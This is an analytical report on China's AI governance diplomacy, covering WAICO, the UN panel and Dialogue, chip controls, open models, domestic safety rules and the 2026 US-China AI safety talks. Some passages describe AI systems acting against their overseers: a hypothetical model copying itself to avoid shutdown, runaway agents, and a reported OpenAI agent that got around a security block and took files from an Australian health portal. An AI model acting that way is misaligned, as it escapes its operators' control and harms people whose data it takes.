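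The five thousand training places come to a thousand a year, or about eight for each of the roughly 130 countries that count themselves as developing at the UN. Eight trained officials could make a real difference to a small ministry that has none, but they cannot build a national AI industry. MAZU may be an easier promise to check, by looking at whether a country receives usable storm warnings.

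China published a progress report on the 2024 plan in October 2026, at a forum in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing. When asked about the report, Guo spoke of digital sovereignty and of each country's right to the "foundational capabilities" for developing AI independently. His remarks in Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026) include no figures for trainees, completed projects or spending, and do not show whether China held the ten programs it had promised to hold by the end of 2025.

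The evidence for individual events is firmer. A workshop at Peking University from 7 to 12 September 2026 drew representatives of 37 countries for discussions and site visits, according to the Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026). At the opening, Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin said that capacity-building should help countries develop on their own instead of just giving them things. A week of talks and visits hardly meets that standard. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), by researchers at Fudan University, similarly argues that cooperation should go beyond equipment sales and short courses to local computing, data management and models in neglected languages. Judging by the public evidence, China has delivered short courses and promised some of the other support.

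### The UN, chips and open models

China wants the UN to be the main channel for AI rules, and it has backed the two bodies that the General Assembly created on 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts who assess the technology's risks and opportunities. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss policy and receives the panel's reports. Xinhua reported that during the debate in New York, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' bloc, and asked that governance respect sovereignty, fairness and transparency. The first Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026 and discussed the panel's preliminary findings. The next is due in New York in 2027.

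By then the Foreign Ministry had a coordinator for AI affairs, Sun Xiaobo, who praised both the panel and the Dialogue in August 2026. *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (Sun, 2026) links the UN's role to a larger voice for developing countries. China gives up little by supporting the two bodies, because the panel does not prescribe policy and the Dialogue does not make law. China also has more support in the General Assembly than in the G7, where it has no seat.

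Its complaint about rules written by a few rich countries still has substance. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven international governance initiatives from outside the UN and found that 118 countries had taken part in none of them. The G7's code is voluntary, but companies and regulators elsewhere may come to treat it as the standard, and countries that had no say in it would then have to adapt.

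China bases its argument about chips on the equal right to develop AI. Only a few companies can make the processors that advanced systems need, so a government that controls those companies' exports decides which other countries may build such systems. China objects, as it did in its 2021 paper on military AI, that this stretches the idea of national security too far, while Washington points to the chips' military uses. The AI divide, the gap between countries that have advanced AI and those that lack it, is a weaker part of China's case. Most poor countries lack computing power because they cannot afford data centers or the electricity to run them, and they would still lack it if Washington sold chips to everyone. Yao argues that export controls and diverging standards also raise costs for smaller countries, a plausible but more modest claim. China itself requires licenses for exports of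 certain rare earths, so it does not reject such controls when it holds the scarce material.

Open models are China's most practical answer to the divide. When a company releases a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, others can run and alter the model on their own machines, and the company cannot later cut them off. Li puts total downloads of Chinese open models above ten billion, though one user or automated program can download a model many times. Yao gives the example of the Malaysian company Skyvast Cloud, which runs DeepSeek's models on Chinese AI chips, and calls Malaysia's system sovereign. Malaysia can keep its data at home and adapt the software, but it must still buy the next generation of chips, in this case from a Chinese seller.

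### The same themes in other forums

China has repeated these positions in regional and bilateral texts, usually with a small addition to suit the audience. None of the texts below creates an enforceable duty.

| Date | Text | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Consensus on responsible generative AI, from the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen | Brings companies and researchers into a Chinese-hosted forum |
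| April 2024 | Chair's statement on AI, from the China-Africa internet forum in Xiamen | Applies the development agenda to Africa |
| May 2024 | Declaration with France on AI and global governance | Shows common ground with a G7 member |
| July 2025 | BRICS leaders' statement on AI governance | Puts the UN at the center and rejects duplicate structures |
| July 2025 | Standards section of the Global AI Governance Action Plan | Supports work through the international standards bodies ITU, ISO and IEC |
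| September 2025 | Tianjin Declaration of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation | Supports the UN's central coordinating role |

An AI text by the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's heads of state covers funding more fully. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, members may fund one another's AI projects through the group's association of banks, but only voluntarily.

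### Influence, information and the UN

Critics see WAICO as a way for China to gain influence. China proposed it, hosts it and was first to ratify it, and Chinese companies stand to gain if members adopt compatible standards and Chinese models. China's defenders say that developing countries need the help and remain free to work with anyone else. Both views can be right. The United States also promotes its AI products abroad, and a country may benefit from having two suppliers compete for its business. The influence would become a problem if members found it hard to leave, for instance because their public services depended on Chinese hardware or their officials had written Chinese technical standards into law.

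The charge that China is exporting state control of information is harder to answer. Under the 2023 Initiative, a foreign company respects a country's sovereignty by obeying its laws, even if they forbid chatbots to discuss a disputed election. Such a ban is plausible, since China's own rules for generative AI require output to uphold "core socialist values". Sun defends sovereignty as a protection for cultural diversity, and says that AI should not reflect the culture of one country only. That is a fair point for languages that the big American models serve badly, but protecting a language does not require letting the government decide what people may read in it. Nothing in the official accounts of WAICO requires members to censor anything. The more likely effect is that governments that already censor will meet no objection there.

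The 38 founding members have also accepted very few obligations. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 members, opened a binding treaty on AI and human rights for signature in 2024, and parties must bring their laws and practice into line with it. WAICO's members, by contrast, have a promise that they will not face unnecessary constraints. China's defenders can argue that a light agreement attracts countries that would never sign a demanding one, and that governance has to begin somewhere. The state-run *Economic Daily* (2026) argues that action is urgent because AI is advancing quickly while governance lags and remains fragmented. But a new organization reduces fragmentation only if others give way to it or work closely with it.

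This raises the question of whether WAICO competes with the UN. China had endorsed the BRICS statement against duplicate structures less than three weeks before Li Qiang proposed a new one, and WAICO's work on standards overlaps with that of the ITU, a UN agency. But WAICO could also train officials and match buyers with suppliers, which the UN's panel and Dialogue do not do. Secretary-General António Guterres clearly did not treat WAICO as an enemy of the UN. He attended the signing and the next day called the organization a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries" or companies and that every nation needs a seat at the table. Chinese officials can read that as support for WAICO, but the General Assembly comes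 closer to including every nation, with 193 member countries, five times as many as have signed the agreement in Shanghai.

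## AI safety and the talks with the United States

China's official warnings about AI have become more specific since 2018. That October, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable". Most of his speech was about the AI industry he wanted officials to build.

In July 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council's first meeting on AI that the technology must not become a "runaway wild horse". He wanted people to be able to stop a system at critical moments. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January 2025 that disorderly competition between countries could become a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. He also compared AI to a car, whose driver needs working brakes to accelerate with confidence. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said that AI must remain "always under human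 control".

### Three meanings of one word

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so an official who promises AI *anquan* may have any of several dangers in mind. One is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop a system, such as a model that copies itself to another server to avoid being shut down. Another is a failure of content control, such as a chatbot discussing the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. A third is a threat to national security, such as a foreign spy service using AI to break into the power grid.

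China's binding AI rules deal mostly with content. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on what it produces. A technical document from 2024 lists 31 risks they should check for, including violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and infringements of other people's rights. A model could pass these checks and still be good at evading its operators' control.

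Xi's phrase about human control is therefore more informative than a general call for *anquan*. According to Xinhua, he used it again when he met President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and said the two countries should coordinate to prevent AI safety risks.

### Summits, promises and who is bound

China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, accepting that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it took part in the ministers' session but did not sign their statement, which called for governments to work out thresholds for severe risks. In Paris in February 2025, it signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. A year later in New Delhi, China and the United States endorsed a declaration based on voluntary measures. Of these texts, the Seoul statement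 called for the most detailed government work on dangerous models, but it is unclear whether that is why China did not sign it.

The China AI Safety and Development Association debuted around the time of the Paris summit. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the consultancy Concordia AI and the industry ministry's academy, CAICT. They represent China in discussions with foreign safety institutes, advise officials and do research, mostly under their own names. The association lacks the standing of Britain's AI Security Institute, which belongs to a government department, has its own budget and staff, and tests leading companies' models, often before release. Its looser form may make it easier for experts to keep talking when governments are not, but an understanding with it does not commit the Chinese state.

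In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, promised through an industry alliance tied to CAICT to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behavior, protect data and study the risks of advanced systems. Zhipu had already signed a similar international pledge in Seoul.

The AI Safety Governance Framework comes from China's cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the internet regulator. Version 1.0, from September 2024, divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those arising from its use, and it mentioned that AI might one day escape human control. Version 2.0, a year later, focused more on catastrophic misuse, called for grading risks and added a principle on preventing loss of control. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026.

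Scientists have called for stricter limits on AI than the Chinese government has. In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers proposed "red lines" for AI, including that no system should help build weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without human approval. A second group, meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, asked governments to set verifiable red lines and developers to show that their systems were safe before deploying them. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, signed both statements.

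| Text | Who made it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Internet regulator and other agencies | Companies serving the public in China |
| Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations | Governments | Nobody in law; signatories can be held to their word |
| Company safety commitments, 2024 | Seventeen Chinese companies | The signatories, without legal penalties |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024–2026 | Standards committee | Nobody directly, though it can shape later standards |
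| Beijing and Shanghai statements, 2024 and 2025 | Individual scientists | Nobody |

### From Woodside to Beijing

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and discussed AI's risks and global governance, according to *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CCTV. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

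The one specific result came in Lima that November, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed to develop military AI prudently. The nuclear statement covers the final decision but not the information behind it. If a president ordered a launch because an AI warning system wrongly reported incoming missiles, a human would still have made the decision.

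Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy wants to extend the Lima statement to other nuclear powers and add detailed rules for assessing risks. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. His proposals appear in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a survey of Chinese opinion in Concordia AI's newsletter aisafetychina.

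The second round of talks that Wang Yi and Jake Sullivan had planned in August 2024 did not take place. The two governments held no further formal discussion of AI risks until 2026, a break that aisafetychina calls a two-year freeze. It ended when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 and agreed with Xi to start an intergovernmental dialogue.

The Chinese announcement gave no agenda. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", such as terrorists or criminals. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, spoke more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety. Bessent's aim would be awkward for Beijing if it covered open models, because China presents its open models as help for poorer countries, and anyone can download published weights, including terrorist groups.

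Chinese specialists mostly favored limited cooperation over a comprehensive agreement. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center, called a sweeping framework unrealistic and suggested technical exchanges on testing, joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. She warned that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also favored sharing incident reports and testing methods, but said China would not accept compliance rules "defined unilaterally by the US".

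### The September agreement

Bessent had expected talks within four to eight weeks of the Beijing summit, but they began eighteen weeks after it. On 20 September he met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters to discuss trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry described this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

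A department head from the Foreign Ministry had led the Chinese side in Geneva. Assigning AI safety to a vice premier gave it more political weight but also placed it beside tariffs, and either side might be tempted to trade concessions on one for concessions on the other. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, kept chip controls off the agenda, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary from a Chinese business site. Bessent named runaway agents, AI programs that act on their own and escape control, as a shared risk, and said the two sides planned an emergency line, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

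Just before the New York meeting, CNN reported that US forces had prepared to board a merchant ship after an American intelligence analyst's chatbot wrongly concluded that it was carrying nuclear material. Someone caught the error before they boarded. Huxiu adds that the ship was Chinese, and argues from the timing that the incident led to the new communication channel. However, the governments had already agreed in May to talk, and Xiao had proposed such a channel before that, though the incident probably made the need for one more obvious.

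Xi's state visit to Washington took place from 23 to 25 September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments then published matching summaries, which said they had agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. In the versions quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese wrote "in November 2026". The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

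Neither summary defined an incident, so it is unclear whether Washington should have alerted Beijing to a case like one CCTV describes from June 2026. An OpenAI agent collecting Australian medical data got around a security measure that had blocked it, entered a government health institute's data portal, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI later apologized. The victim was Australian and nobody in China was harmed, so a channel confined to emergencies between the two countries would leave the case out. A channel meant to help both countries learn about loss of control would include it, because the agent's escape from its limits would interest anyone running similar systems.

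Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to CCTV, cites a person involved in the Chinese negotiations who says the two sides could use the November talks to discuss which failures count as serious. They could then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to include, and what should happen if one side doesn't report an incident. These are the right questions, and the last is the hardest because a government that hides an incident can also hide that it broke the reporting rule.

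It is also unclear whether the channel is operating. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood it was already running, while Huxiu described it as still a concept. By mid-November the public still did not know who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

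### What happened in November

On 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that there was no commitment to slow AI development.

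Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. Xinhua names the senior officials Cai Qi, Wang Yi, He Lifeng and Huang Kunming on the Chinese side. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favored "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI.

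Bessent made the most specific claim the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, he gives two versions of what the leaders agreed. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Only the second version would allow drones to choose their own targets after an officer orders an attack.

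Xinhua's account includes only Xi's general remark about human control and does not mention military decisions. The evidence for the military understanding is therefore an American official's description, whereas both governments had published the Lima wording. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work.

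There is also no public sign of a separate session between AI officials. Xinhua mentioned none in Shenzhen. On 24 November Gilad Abiri wrote in the Chinese business outlet Caixin that the next dialogue was still due that month. By early December neither government had published an agenda, a list of delegates or a joint text. The leaders' meeting may have served as the November round, or officials may have met quietly or missed the date. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Abiri wants the talks to turn to what developers must do before they release a powerful system, since an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong.

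### A dialogue of two and the UN

On 28 September a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether a dialogue between two powers marked a change in China's position, and whether it could be an adequate framework for governing AI. Guo repeated that the UN should be the main channel. He added that talks with Washington were "an important pathway" for developing AI for good and part of a stable relationship. His reply, in Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), implies that the talks can coexist with the UN's role, but he did not say whether the dialogue was adequate.

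His position is reasonable for the incident channel, since an urgent warning between two militaries shouldn't have to wait for a UN meeting. It is harder to defend if China and the United States start writing rules for everyone. On 23 October, Wang Yi told two American visitors that the two countries should discuss rules and standards that could apply worldwide, Xinhua's Russian service reported. Three weeks later, Mao Ning of the foreign ministry criticized "closed, exclusive" circles when asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, according to China News Service.

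Chinese experts disagree on this point too. In the survey by aisafetychina, researchers at CICIR argue that only China and the United States can bring the rest of the world into an effective system. Cai warns against a closed club of technological powers and wants developing countries included. China could reconcile the two approaches by taking its agreements with Washington to the UN, as Sun proposes for the nuclear statement, but it has not announced a procedure for doing so.

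### Concern or positioning

Some evidence suggests that Chinese leaders sincerely worry about catastrophic AI. Xi raised the issue of controlling AI in 2018, before it could win him much credit abroad, and in April 2025 he told the Politburo that AI brought "unprecedented" risks as well as opportunities. The standards committee wrote its framework largely for Chinese developers. The Communist Party also has its own reasons to fear AI that nobody can direct, given the weight it puts on political control.

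China's calls for AI safety can be read as diplomatic positioning because they have so far required little of China. The headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasts Xi, who urged safeguards at the White House, with Trump, who resisted them. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that the pattern recurred in Shenzhen. China could look like the responsible power without having to implement a strict proposal. At home it enforces rules on what chatbots may say, but relies mainly on guidance and company promises to prevent loss of control over AI.

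On 8 September, American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, or training their models on the outputs of American models. China kept talking to the United States afterward, which Huxiu treats as a sign that both sides were keeping competition separate from safety. But China's willingness to keep talking is weak evidence that it was concerned about AI, because it could also gain lower tariffs from the same talks.

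The two motives are compatible, and the worry is probably real. But China has not yet shown that it would make a significant sacrifice to act on it, such as holding back a popular open model because a terrorist could misuse it. Warning Washington about a failure in a Chinese model would also be a sacrifice, since it would embarrass a Chinese company and give a rival useful information. Neither government has reported sending a warning through the new channel.
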